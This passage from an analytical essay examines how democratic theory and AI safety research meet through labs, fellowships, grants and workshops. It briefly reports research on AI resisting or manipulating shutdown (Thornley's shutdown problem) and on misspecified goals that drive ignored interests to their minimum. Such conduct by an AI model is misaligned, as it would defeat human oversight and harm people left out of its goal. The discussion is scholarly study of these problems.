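The lab's most distinctive proposal is in the governance part of its programme. Lazar starts from the problem, which faces the whole safety field, that addressing the risks of AGI "incentivises centralising authority". A government can inspect five licensed developers far more easily than five thousand unlicensed ones. A society might therefore avoid the worst outcomes of AGI in a way that badly damages the liberal democracy it wanted to protect.

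Lazar's answer is a decentralised economy of AI agents in which people have agents of their own. With Sayash Kapoor and the legal scholar Noam Kolt, he had argued in 2025 for "agent advocates", which users control, over "platform agents", which the big technology companies control. A property website's agent, for example, could steer tenants towards landlords who pay the website, record how much each tenant can afford and make it hard to switch to a rival. An advocate would search every site, keep the tenant's budget private and bargain for a lower rent. Lazar also wants developers to design the models themselves to protect their users' basic liberal rights.

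Advocates would protect people from platforms but only partly solve the problem that Lazar begins with. They spread control over the use of AI, but he worries about safety measures that centralise control over its development. A regulator that licensed a few laboratories would still decide which models the advocates could run on, and the laboratories could change or withdraw those models.

Another difficulty is that some AI agents are more capable than others. 赵 (Zhao, 2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, reports a talk at Harvard by Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory. The company had found that stronger models consistently outperformed weaker ones in negotiations, and that the people they represented did not notice. A tenant with a cheap agent could lose to a landlord with an expensive one and still be satisfied. Decentralisation would then preserve everyone's freedom to choose an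 agent, but the gains would go to whoever could pay for the best. Publicly funded access to good agents might help, as legal aid helps poor defendants.

Safety researchers would have a different objection, that millions of independent agents are harder to watch than a few central ones, and a dangerous agent would be harder to stop. Lazar has worked on part of this problem too, in a 2025 paper on infrastructure for AI agents. The paper calls for shared protocols outside the agents, because training each agent to behave well doesn't determine how different agents will treat one another.

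### Whether safety researchers changed the lab's agenda

Lazar writes mostly about new models when he describes how his thinking developed. In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning* he names GPT-4, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as turning points, with a recent incident involving several agents as a possible fourth. In MINT Lab's *Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates*, he recalls predicting capable agents in a February 2023 talk, after reading about Toolformer, a language model that had learned to use outside software. He had already written in the Tanner Lectures about "universal intermediaries", AI systems that would stand between people and everything they do online. He began using coding agents himself in September 2025 and found that stalled projects started to work with the models released late that year. He does not mention a conversation with a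 safety researcher in this account.

There is some evidence on the other side. Lazar's lectures on catastrophic risk began about three months after the Stanford workshop, and in the following years he was often among safety researchers, including during a part-time post at Google DeepMind in 2025. A third of the lab's programme is now organised around alignment, a safety concept, and depends on it. But the case for agent advocates would still stand without it, because in 2025 Lazar and his co-authors based that case on surveillance and the difficulty of leaving a platform. The argument about catastrophic risk and centralised authority was added later.

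David Thorstad, a philosopher affiliated with the MINT lab, argued that the singularity hypothesis, which predicts runaway growth in machine intelligence, rests on poorly supported assumptions.

Lazar attributes his new urgency to better models, which are a likelier cause than contact with the safety field. That contact probably did more to shape the lab's methods, especially its use of model evaluations, and it opened a career path for at least one student. His central concern with who holds power, and by what right, predates both the contact and the better models.

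### Allen's power-sharing liberalism

GETTING-Plurality (Governance of Emerging Technology and Tech Innovations for Next-Gen Governance) is a looser organisation than MINT. Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation's *Technology & Democracy* describes it as a network of philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists, lawyers and technologists. Its members include Lazar, Bruce Schneier, Glen Weyl and Aviv Ovadya. They write policy papers, hold workshops and give evidence to legislators. Some of the lab's staff also study models, and three of them have published a framework for judging the moral intelligence of AI, which is close to MINT's work on normative competence.

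Allen calls her political philosophy power-sharing liberalism. Allen, Hubbard and colleagues apply it to technology in *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2024). They argue that technology should advance human flourishing, and that people cannot flourish without autonomy, which includes both protection from interference and a share in governing. In their view, autonomy requires democracy because everyone lives under rules that others help to make. They argue that it also requires an economic position from which people can use their rights.

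Many liberals would accept the first two steps but protect only privacy, free expression and freedom from discrimination. Allen and colleagues think existing AI rules make this mistake by neglecting the right to take part. They also compare products that offer convenience and distraction to autocrats who offer their subjects prosperity in exchange for freedom. People who accept such products lose some ability to understand what is happening to them and to choose whether to take part.

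In the fourth step, Allen and colleagues say technology should extend what people can do and keep them in productive work, because work gives them power as well as income. An aligned system that did all the work would fail this standard even if everyone received a generous income. This concern is similar to the one about gradual disempowerment, but Allen considers losing a productive role bad in itself, even if the government still listens to its citizens.

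This view goes back to "How AI Fails Us", a paper by Allen and several co-authors. She told Gultasli that the leading AI companies work from the false premise that there is a single kind of intelligence, which machines are meant to copy and then surpass. In her view, people and machines have many different kinds of intelligence, and developers should build systems that help these work together. A safety researcher could accept all this and still worry, because a system can be dangerous without resembling a human mind.

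### The roadmap and Reich's comments

Allen and colleagues turn the philosophy into six tasks for government: preventing harm, keeping humans in control of new AI capabilities, stopping criminals and hostile states, investing in public goods, training people, and strengthening democracy. They separate the risks of what a system can do from the risks of how people use it. For example, a program that advises judges on bail may be biased because of its training data. Even an unbiased program could weaken the courts if judges came to rely on it and the public stopped regarding the decisions as theirs, a problem that safety tests of the model alone would miss.

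The roadmap also addresses the dispute between safety and ethics researchers. Allen and colleagues call the choice between present harms and existential risk "a false dichotomy" that good organisation can resolve. Existing agencies would handle discrimination, fraud and similar harms, while a new body would license laboratories whose models might have new capabilities and set conditions for releasing those models. The proposal resembles the licensing scheme Tom Davidson proposed three months earlier, even though Allen and colleagues say that people who believe in extreme risk have "taken cues from science fiction".

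This works for tasks that can run side by side. A government can inspect restaurants and plan for pandemics without deciding which matters more in principle. It works less well when the two aims need opposite policies. For example, publishing a powerful model openly would weaken the big companies but also give criminals access to it. Whether to publish it depends partly on how likely catastrophe is, which is what the two camps disagree about. The licensing body would also hold the kind of central authority that worries Lazar.

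Allen presented the roadmap at a session of the network, with Rob Reich as commentator. Reich is a political theorist at Stanford who is also editing Lazar's Tanner book. The Ash Center's *A Roadmap for Governing AI* has a video of their conversation. The preprint thanks Pascal and two others by name for their comments but not Reich, so it gives no sign that he changed the argument. Even if he did, the exchange was between two political theorists.

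The roadmap draws more visibly on safety research. Allen and colleagues cite work by Toby Shevlane and others on evaluating models, and they want officials to check the most advanced systems for catastrophic capabilities before release. Without the idea that dangerous abilities can emerge during training, they would have little reason to propose licences for laboratories. The roadmap's use of safety concepts means it partly passes the second test, though Allen and colleagues probably took the idea from reading and from government policy. President Biden had already called for similar evaluations in his executive order on AI.

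### People who moved to AI companies

A lab can also have an effect through the people who leave it. The obvious examples are three former members of GETTING-Plurality, two of whom joined AI companies.

Divya Siddarth was already directing the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that seeks to give ordinary people a say over new technology, while she held a position in Allen's network, as Journal of Democracy's *Divya Siddarth* shows. She is still its executive director. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, she has also been AI and democracy lead at the UK's AI Safety Institute. That job is evidence under the third test, which looks for posts that cross the two fields, although nothing connects its creation to Harvard.

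Saffron Huang founded the project with Siddarth in September 2022. She too worked at the UK institute. According to *Saffron Huang* (Knight First Amendment Institute), she is now on Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use AI. She remains an adviser to the project.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She resigned in February 2026 over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She has since joined the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside Anthropic that also includes Huang's team, though the network's alumni list still shows her at OpenAI.

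Hitzig's time at OpenAI is the best-documented test of whether such people influence their employers, and the result was discouraging. Madhyamam Online's *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of Facebook-style drift* reports that she had hoped to help the company anticipate the problems it would cause, but came to think it had stopped asking the questions she had joined to answer. She may have won smaller arguments that never became public, but she lost the one over ChatGPT ads and resigned.

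In early 2026 Lorenzo Manuali of MINT criticised Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how its models should behave, because the public had no way to contribute to it. Anthropic had earlier partnered with Huang's non-profit on an experiment in writing such rules with public input. It also hired one of the non-profit's founders, but this evidently did not make public input a regular part of the process.

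Anthropic gave Hitzig the job of connecting its economic research to the training of its models, which offers an outside scholar a direct route to influence. The company also promises that the institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". In September 2026 McCrory said that his team was exploring whether Anthropic could steer its technology towards helping workers and away from replacing them, but added, "I don't actually know if it's possible or not" (The Harvard Crimson, *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI*, 2026).

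Allen has wanted this for years, but McCrory took the idea from economics, where it is called directed technical change, rather than from Allen's former colleagues. Daron Acemoglu, the economist who did most to develop it, co-wrote "How AI Fails Us" with Allen, so she and McCrory may have drawn on the same source.

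## Fellowships and grants that paid people to work across the two fields

Few political theorists will ever join a university AI lab or an AI company, but a fellowship pays for a few months of work on AI and lets them return to their own departments. Two AI safety organisations have recruited scholars from outside computer science in this way. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, paid philosophers to work there for seven months in 2023. Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) has run fellowships of about three months since 2022 and has wanted political theorists from the start. Both organisations published lists of their fellows' work in 2023, and neither includes a project on democracy.

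### From application to publication

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offered each of eight fellows a $60,000 grant, $20,000 for housing, travel, and two free meals a day, according to its job advert, *Research Fellow*. Applicants had to hold or be studying for a doctorate in philosophy, but did not need to know anything about AI. This let political philosophers apply but excluded theorists who had trained in politics or law, including some democratic theorists. On paper, it would have excluded Seth Lazar, whose doctorate is in political theory.

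CAIS also suggested questions for fellows to work on. Some were close to political theory, such as whether to align AI with human values, human intentions or social processes, and what advantages centralised and decentralised systems have. It also invited criticism of the standard arguments about existential risk, but it did not ask who should control advanced AI or what would give them the right to do so. CAIS's *About Us* names Nick Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers as examples of philosophers who had helped to build the field, but none of them is known for work on democracy.

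Fellows had limited room to pursue their own research agendas. In the discussion under *Announcing a Philosophy Fellowship for AI Safety*, an applicant asked whether fellows could continue their existing research. An organiser replied that they could if it was "aligned with the sort of work we're excited to see", but would otherwise have to do it in their free time.

These programmes mostly teach fellows about AI risk, rather than teaching AI researchers about the fellows' disciplines. PIBBSS fellows join reading groups on AI risk before they start, while their mentors learn about a fellow's discipline mainly from the fellow. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists 13 guest speakers, including four AI researchers and nine philosophers and ethicists. Some speakers specialised in ethics, decision theory or the philosophy of mind, but none worked mainly on democracy.

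PIBBSS relies on mentors more than CAIS did. It pairs most fellows with an AI alignment researcher, so a theorist of legitimacy has to find one who sees a use for the subject. Applicants do not need their own project, because the organisers help them develop one and find a mentor during the interviews. A few fellows in 2023 worked without a mentor, but only when the organisers were already excited about the idea.

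The Future Impact Group (FIG), which runs a part-time remote fellowship, shows how much a fellow's work depends on the mentor. Under *AI Philosophy*, FIG advertised a spring 2025 project on "agentic inequality", or unequal access to capable AI agents. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at Google DeepMind, and Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation led the project. A junior researcher who joined them could work on a question about power without first persuading anyone that it belonged in AI safety. In the same round, Elliott Thornley, one of the 2023 CAIS fellows, offered projects in decision theory, his own subject. Fellows who become mentors tend to pass on what they know, so the choice of the first cohort affects later ones.

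Halfway through its philosophy fellowship, CAIS posted the fellows' drafts on the AI Alignment Forum to get comments, according to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. It also arranged a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, edited by one of the fellows, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, and CAIS's founder, Dan Hendrycks. Safety researchers read the forum and analytic philosophers read the journal, so a draft about democratic authority would have reached few people who could judge whether it was original.

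### What the CAIS philosophers wrote

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship in February 2023, a month after it began. According to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*, the money also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness (a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it) and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Eight fellows at the advertised rate would have cost $640,000, less than half the total.

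The Center for AI Safety reported that the fellows produced eighteen original papers. Its news list names thirteen papers and drafts, not counting opinion pieces and a blog post, and none of the thirteen has a title about democracy, legitimacy or political power. The closest is "The Polarity Problem", by Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, which is about power among future AI systems and is part of Kirk-Giannini's work on cooperation and conflict between them. Even if all the unnamed papers were about political power, they would make up less than a third of the eighteen.

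Several of the papers come close to a political question but don't address it. Thornley's "The Shutdown Problem" is about how to design a capable agent that neither prevents people from pressing its off switch nor manipulates them into pressing it. He shows that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often do one or the other. The problem is hard even when a single trustworthy person controls the switch. But in a government or a company, people may disagree about when to press it, and whoever controls it could shut down an agent that was protecting someone else. A political philosopher could have taken Thornley's design as given and asked who should control the switch and who could overrule them.

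Two of the fellows, Jacqueline Harding and Kirk-Giannini, later took a different approach to such questions in *What Is AI Safety?*, which defines the field broadly. They had already argued in the *Boston Globe* in July 2023, during the fellowship, that people should worry about both present and future AI. The fellowship at least gave them time to learn how safety researchers think, but a philosopher could object to a narrow definition of safety without drawing on political theory.

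The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had changed its questions by 2026. Its *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026) begins with the distribution of power and wealth and the public oversight of AI developers. The fellowship ran from June to August and recruited economists, lawyers, international relations scholars and people in neighbouring disciplines. Christian Turner, a law professor, was among those selected, according to the University of Georgia School of Law's *Turner, Christian*. The first eight guest speakers announced included three law professors, two economists and one political scientist.

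This new programme crosses the two fields, so it counts as evidence under the third test, but what led to it is uncertain. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) presents the fellowship as building on the success of its earlier one, which CAIS later said had led to more than 25 papers and a forthcoming book. It attributes the new questions to rapid progress in AI and credits no political theorist with suggesting them. The format may also put theorists off, because CAIS particularly wanted research that could produce something within three to six months, and a political theorist may spend that long on the first draft of an article.

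### PIBBSS and the missing theorists

After their first fellowship in 2022, which had 20 fellows and 14 mentors, the PIBBSS organisers admitted that they had done poorly at attracting people from legal and political theory and called this a missed opportunity. They also found that academic careers pushed fellows towards slow journal papers, while the organisers wanted quicker forum posts, and they planned to be more careful about accepting people with such conflicting incentives. That would have made it harder to recruit young political theorists, who usually need journal articles to get a job.

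The second fellowship, from June to September 2023, had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. According to Nora and Dusan's *Retrospective* (2024), the fellows spent the first half at home and the second half in a shared office in Prague. They wrote three reports on their goals and progress, each with a "theory of change" explaining how the research would help, and presented their results at a symposium that drew about 170 people. Most of them studied natural systems, such as brains and ant colonies. Nora and Dusan still thought social systems had lessons to offer, but said they had attracted more interest from neuroscientists, evolutionary theorists and similar groups. Recruiting through personal networks would make that pattern hard to change, because neuroscientists mostly know other neuroscientists.

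Three of the 18 fellows worked on law, norms or government. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed making AI developers pay for the harm they cause even when they were not careless, with punitive damages to cover risks too large to insure. Sammy Martin analysed how people might misuse transformative AI and outlined six strategies for governing its development. Ninell Oldenburg built a simulation in which artificial agents work out a community's rules by watching who follows and who breaks them.

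Oldenburg's agents assume that a shared set of rules exists, and the simulation tests whether they settle on a stable one. Stability matters to safety researchers because an AI that learns local rules is easier to live with. But stable rules, such as those of a caste system, may be unfair or impossible for the people bound by them to change. A political theorist on the project could have added a way for the agents to contest a rule and then checked whether newcomers still learned it.

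Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for the fellowship, a sixth of the CAIS grant, or about $13,300 per fellow. According to the funder's description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2023)*, fellows would study parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems. The description does not mention social systems, although they are part of the organisation's name.

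In *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* (2026), PIBBSS still lists "political and economic theory" among the relevant fields. The call is for about 20 researchers to work in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS offers them $3,000 a month and free accommodation, and reports having more than 73 alumni. Recruiting one or two mentors who study institutions would probably do more to attract theorists than naming their field in an advert, because applicants could see whom they might work with.

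### Programmes that begin with democracy

Georgetown University's Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Citizenship, in Washington, studies how AI changes citizens' everyday role in politics. It is partly based in the university's government department. The initiative began with a seed grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US government agency, according to Georgetown University's *About* page. The NEH has supported similar work elsewhere and announced $2.72 million in one set of awards for research centres on the cultural implications of AI.

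Georgetown University's *Fellowships* offers six scholars $10,000 each for an academic year of workshops, public events and joint publications. Together, the six receive less than one CAIS fellow did in seven months. A postdoctoral fellow earns $70,000 and teaches two courses on AI and citizenship. A democratic theorist would fit in easily but would not have an alignment researcher as a mentor. Fellows could spend the year discussing how AI affects citizens without learning how a laboratory decides a model is safe to release.

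The Collective Intelligence Project, Divya Siddarth's non-profit, comes closer to bringing the two fields together. It seeks three researchers for its *CIP Research Fellowship*, preferably political scientists, sociologists or computer scientists who are finishing a doctorate or have just finished one. One would compare public attitudes to AI across countries, one would study how people argue about AI when they deliberate, and one would examine what kinds of regulation people want. They would use the organisation's surveys, which cover more than 70 countries, and Weval, a platform on which outside groups write tests for AI models. A fellow could therefore ask people what they expect of an AI system and then test whether existing models provide it.

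The selection rules still leave out part of democratic theory. Applicants must describe their experience with large datasets, which suits scholars of public opinion better than scholars of authority. Suppose a survey found that most people in a country would let AI allocate hospital beds. A fellow could show how that support varies with age or trust in government, but more survey data would not settle whether a majority may impose the system on patients who object.

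The work is also part-time, at five to ten hours a week for six to nine months, or 130 to 390 hours in total, compared with roughly 1,200 for a full-time CAIS fellow. The organisation pays in four instalments, the last when the fellow submits a paper to a journal or conference. This protects it against unfinished projects but also rewards fellows for choosing questions they can answer with the data at hand.

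### Grants from safety donors

Some safety funding went directly to political philosophers. The Survival and Flourishing donor-advised fund gave Lazar's MINT Lab $480,000, a third of what Open Philanthropy gave CAIS. Stone writes in *MINT Lab Secures Grant for Sociotechnical AI Safety Research* that the grant is meant to combine several disciplines with technical research to reduce the direct risks of AI systems that operate "without immediate human supervision". Lazar had called for a sociotechnical approach, so the grant supported an agenda he had helped to write.

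The description is nevertheless about dangerous machines, and it does not mention Lazar's older concern, the authority that companies exercise through algorithms. The lab could study both, and a grant for one may free time for the other. But a donor who judged the project by its stated purpose would look for progress on autonomous systems and have less reason to care whether the lab had also explained who may govern them.

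The AI & Democracy Foundation, a California non-profit led by Aviv Ovadya, mainly develops democratic processes rather than giving grants, but it also tries to influence where other people's money goes. Its *About* page warns of "immense power concentration" and recommends citizens' assemblies and other representative deliberations as a remedy. Its staff have also helped AI companies with pilots in democratic decision-making, an area in which OpenAI had offered grants.

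The AI & Democracy Foundation says in *For funders* that it advises donors, coordinates funding programmes and keeps a public map of what democratic institutions lack. This could help a safety donor who wants to support democracy but does not know the field. But the foundation has a conflict of interest, since an organisation that builds deliberative processes is likely to see a shortage of them. A theorist who puts competition between parties first might tell the same donor to fund investigative journalism or stronger opposition parties. The map is public, so other theorists can at least dispute it.

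### Who chooses the questions

The most detailed account of how funders see the field comes from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which commissioned the interviews behind *AI and Democracy* and employs two of its three authors. *AI and Democracy* lists the interviewees by name but quotes them anonymously, so that they could speak freely. They include Ovadya, Siddarth, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Allen's co-author Sarah Hubbard, and Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Nobody from venture capital and few people close to the Trump administration were interviewed.

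Shevin and colleagues found concern about concentrated corporate power in almost every part of the conversations. They also identified a lack of independent measurement. AI companies design most of the tests that people use to judge their systems, so they have a large say in what counts as a risk. This is a natural subject for joint grants because safety researchers know how to test models and political scientists know how to study institutions. The report advises funders worried about near-term harms and those worried about long-term ones to focus on such shared aims and set aside their disagreements about particular harms.

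Some interviewees distrusted that kind of coordination. One said joint funding had encouraged foundations to decide together and fall into groupthink. Another complained that industry had taken over conferences that used to be good places for radical ideas. Both complaints also apply to fellowships, where a few organisers choose the speakers and the participants, and a young scholar may hope the same people will fund the next project.

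The CAIS fellowship suggests that funders influence which topics fellows choose more than what they conclude. Thornley's "There Are No Coherence Theorems" attacks an argument that safety researchers had used to predict how advanced AI would behave, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that one type of AI system would lower the risk of catastrophe. None of the three had to defend the field's orthodoxy. But they were answering questions that safety researchers already cared about, and a fellow who wanted to ask different ones would have had to do so in their own time.

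Scholars had good reason to take money from these funders, because hardly anyone else was paying. In 2022 few foundations with democracy programmes would have given a philosopher $80,000 to think about superhuman AI. Even in 2025 one of Packard's interviewees wished that all of philanthropy were "more AGI-pilled", meaning readier to believe that AGI may come soon, and blamed the lingering scepticism of some large foundations. The lack of other funders does not explain the list of topics, however, because CAIS could have added a question about who should control AI without spending more.

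The reply has also become weaker as more donors have arrived. Humanity AI, a fund shared by several foundations, has announced more than $18 million in grants, of which $8 million goes to 12 organisations working on subjects such as democratic institutions, workers' rights and journalism, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Democratic theorists now have somewhere else to apply, so they can more easily refuse a safety donor's terms, but the two fields may also have less contact if each can rely on its own funders.

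One of Packard's interviewees had found that people outside the field tend to "fight the hypothetical" and imagine a slightly better ChatGPT when asked about superhuman AI. The interviewee suggested an inexpensive step for foundations that work on democracy, which was to invite their grantees to meet people who expect AI to change everything and have them think through the implications together. Another interviewee was less hopeful about meetings and said that the community "often mistakes convening for influence and expertise for agency".

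## Workshops: Stanford 2023, the post-AGI meetings and Seoul 2026

A workshop lasts a day or two, which is too short to learn another field. What participants gain depends largely on who organises it and what question they set. At Stanford in November 2023, two university centres and Seth Lazar's MINT Lab asked how AI safety could reduce harm. Since July 2025, several people who wrote the safety paper "Gradual Disempowerment" have convened meetings on how people could keep a good life and some influence once AGI exists. The organisers of a workshop in Seoul in July 2026 asked how AI could strengthen democracy and invited many of the people who build software for that purpose.

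### The safety community as seen at Stanford

The Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety took place on 16 and 17 November 2023, less than six months after the extinction statement. MINT Lab organised it with Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society and its Institute for Human-Centered AI. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that the organisers brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. These were roughly the two camps that had quarrelled in public that spring.

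Democratic theory had a smaller role. César Valenzuela, who co-wrote the report, was a doctoral student working partly on democratic theory, and Jacqueline Harding had been one of CAIS's philosophy fellows earlier that year. The organisers asked about present and future harms, which both camps could discuss, but the audience also raised some questions about legitimacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini later argued that the language of harm does not suit such questions.

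Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, opened the workshop with a study of AI safety researchers. She described them as an epistemic community, a group with its own terminology, source texts and claims to knowledge. The community has close ties to effective altruism, to longtermism (which gives great moral weight to future generations) and to the rationalists, an online movement devoted to better reasoning.

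According to Ahmed, four activities sustain the community. Its members discuss ideas and give career advice online, forecast AI progress, publish research, and award large prizes for work on safety problems. Research matters most, and prizes probably matter least. Forecasting also helps with recruitment, because the field's worries look more urgent whenever AI advances faster than forecasters expected.

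Ahmed suggested in the discussion that ethics researchers could learn from how safety researchers had built their field. But a community whose members share beliefs and educational backgrounds can easily exclude other people. For instance, the AI Alignment Forum partly serves as a journal, and its moderators decide who has enough expertise to post there.

### Hadfield-Menell's argument for inclusion

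Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used a theorem from safety research to argue for including more people. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot working for a person who cares about several features of the world but gives it a goal that covers only some of them. The paper compares this person to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food did too.

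In their model, more of any feature is always better for the person. But the features all draw on the same limited resources, so the robot cannot keep raising one without lowering another. Each feature also has a minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot reaches a final state, every feature missing from its goal ends up at its minimum. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature in its goal and get a higher score, so it would not have finished.

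Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The platform's value is the sum of its scores on all four, and a budget limits the sum of the squared scores to 100. If all four scores start at 5, they use the whole budget (4 × 25 = 100) and give a total of 20, the highest possible. If the designer then tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, it will raise each of them to about 7.1 and cut diversity and well-being to zero. The sum of revenue and engagement rises from 10 to 14.1, while the platform's value falls from 20 to 14.1.

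The loss in this example is limited because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. One is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if each feature affects value and the budget separately, each extra unit uses up at least a fixed amount of the budget, and the value it adds per unit of budget shrinks towards zero. The other is that at least one missing feature has a low enough floor. Then, for any level of value, however low, there is a floor low enough that the robot will eventually push the total below that level.

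An example with two people shows how fast this can happen. Ana and Ben share 10 coins, and either of them may go into debt. Someone with s coins has a well-being of 1 − 2⁻ˢ, so each extra coin adds less well-being and each extra coin of debt takes away more. With 5 coins each, both have a well-being of about 0.97. A system that maximises only Ana's coins might give her 20 and leave Ben 10 in debt. Ana's well-being then rises by about 0.03, and Ben's falls to −1,023. Moving another 10 coins from Ben to Ana would take his well-being below minus one million and make almost no difference to hers.

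At Stanford, Hadfield-Menell read each feature in the theorem as the interest of a different person. Under this reading, the same mathematics implies that a system takes resources from people whose interests were left out of its goal to serve everyone else. On the platform, the two people whose interests counted would each gain about 2.1, while the other two would each lose 5. The argument safety researchers make for fearing a misspecified goal is therefore also an argument for bringing more people into the development of AI.

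Some members of the audience doubted that real interests are independent in the way the theorem requires. A person whom a platform ignores may still get accurate news there because the users it does consider want accurate news too. An ignored interest can also support one that counts. For example, a factory owner who cares only about output would not drive the workers' health to its floor, because sick workers produce less.

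A democratic theorist could also object that, although the theorem shows a system's goal should cover everyone's interests, a well-informed despot could write such a goal without giving anyone a vote. The theorem also gives some support to rights and welfare payments, which limit how badly off people can become. For example, if a bankruptcy law cancelled all debts above 10 coins, Ben's losses would stop at 10 coins, even if the system's designers had never heard of him.

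Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies come closer to democratic politics. They suggest building a robot that leaves the features missing from its goal unchanged, which is difficult when nobody has a complete list of them. They also suggest letting the person revise the goal at regular intervals or switch the robot off. They prove that this can steadily improve outcomes if the robot wastes nothing, its goal always covers the features that matter most at the time, and it changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond.

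Elections give voters a similar chance to change a government's goals. But only one person makes revisions in the model, so there is never a dispute about whose revision should count. If Ana controlled the revisions, she could keep leaving Ben out.

Hadfield-Menell had connected alignment with problems of this kind well before the workshop. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which he wrote with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, treats both unfair algorithms and the question of how to combine many people's preferences as alignment problems. It is also unclear whether the new reading of the theorem spread. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem among works on limiting how hard an AI system optimises, not as a reason to include more people. The talk does well on the second test, whether a concept from one group contributes to the other's argument,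 because without the idea of inclusion it would be an ordinary safety talk. There is little sign that the talk had any effect afterwards.

### What the Stanford participants recommended

Several other speakers asked who should set the goals of an AI system. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued that AI could become safer only if people in the Global South took part in governing it, since companies already rely on cheap labour there. She acknowledged that it is hard to say who should speak for the many people without power. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected to the assumption that humans have a single set of desires for AI to match. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech proposed aligning AI with the norms of the communities that use it, and audience members asked which part of a community would decide those norms.

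The audience put a sharper version of this question to researchers from Google DeepMind, who presented STELA, a method of gathering people's views for training. Audience members asked how far a study run by a leading AI company could make a model's rules democratically legitimate. After Anthropic's talk on a similar method, Collective Constitutional AI, they asked whether keeping only the rules with broad support would favour the majority's views. These audience questions were the closest the workshop came to democratic theory.

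Valenzuela and Harding conclude that the best chance of making AI safer is to "widen the coalition" working on it. They name community advocacy groups in particular, which much safety work leaves out, and call for more research on social impact and democratisation. They also report an argument by Stanford's Rishi Bommasani that outsiders cannot tell where to intervene until companies reveal more about how they develop models. For their transparency index, his team assessed developers on 100 indicators and found that none disclosed how its flagship model affected users.

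According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, another question participants raised for later work was how people could stay involved with the rules used to train a model. Citizens can challenge a constitution in court and through civil disobedience long after it was written. If a company surveys the public once and then trains a model, people have no comparable way to object later.

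Lazar and other participants were already planning more events. The most visible later project was the Knight series, for which Lazar recruited authors the following year. His lab's grant from a safety donor also supported sociotechnical research. Both the series and the grant count under the third test, which covers new posts, grants and programmes. But Lazar had made the case for this approach in *Science* before the workshop, so the workshop may only have brought him allies for an existing plan. Harding's later definition of AI safety also fits the workshop's themes, but she had held similar views beforehand.

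### States that no longer need their citizens

The audience objected to Hadfield-Menell that the interests of the powerful and of everyone else often depend on each other. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could end much of this dependence. A large part of their argument comes from political science, though none of the six lists an affiliation with a politics department. They work in computer science, at AI non-profits and at a British research funding agency.

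Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and cooperation, which gives those in charge a reason to look after people even when nobody is voting. They think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

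Their argument about states relies on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive because they needed their subjects' taxes, labour and military service. A government that wants a skilled workforce and a motivated army has reason to build schools and grant political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

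AI could weaken this dependence in several ways. If machines did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them productive. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders, and better surveillance could help the government stop protests before they started. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might no longer understand them well enough to use them against the state.

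This could happen without anyone planning it. A government that keeps people in its army and civil service may fall behind a rival that automates both. Machines also cost less than people and do not build up power bases of their own. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, which makes it harder for the state to protect people's jobs. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop the process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Duvenaud, one of the six, made the same point about obedient systems in a podcast interview with Wiblin recorded in August 2025.

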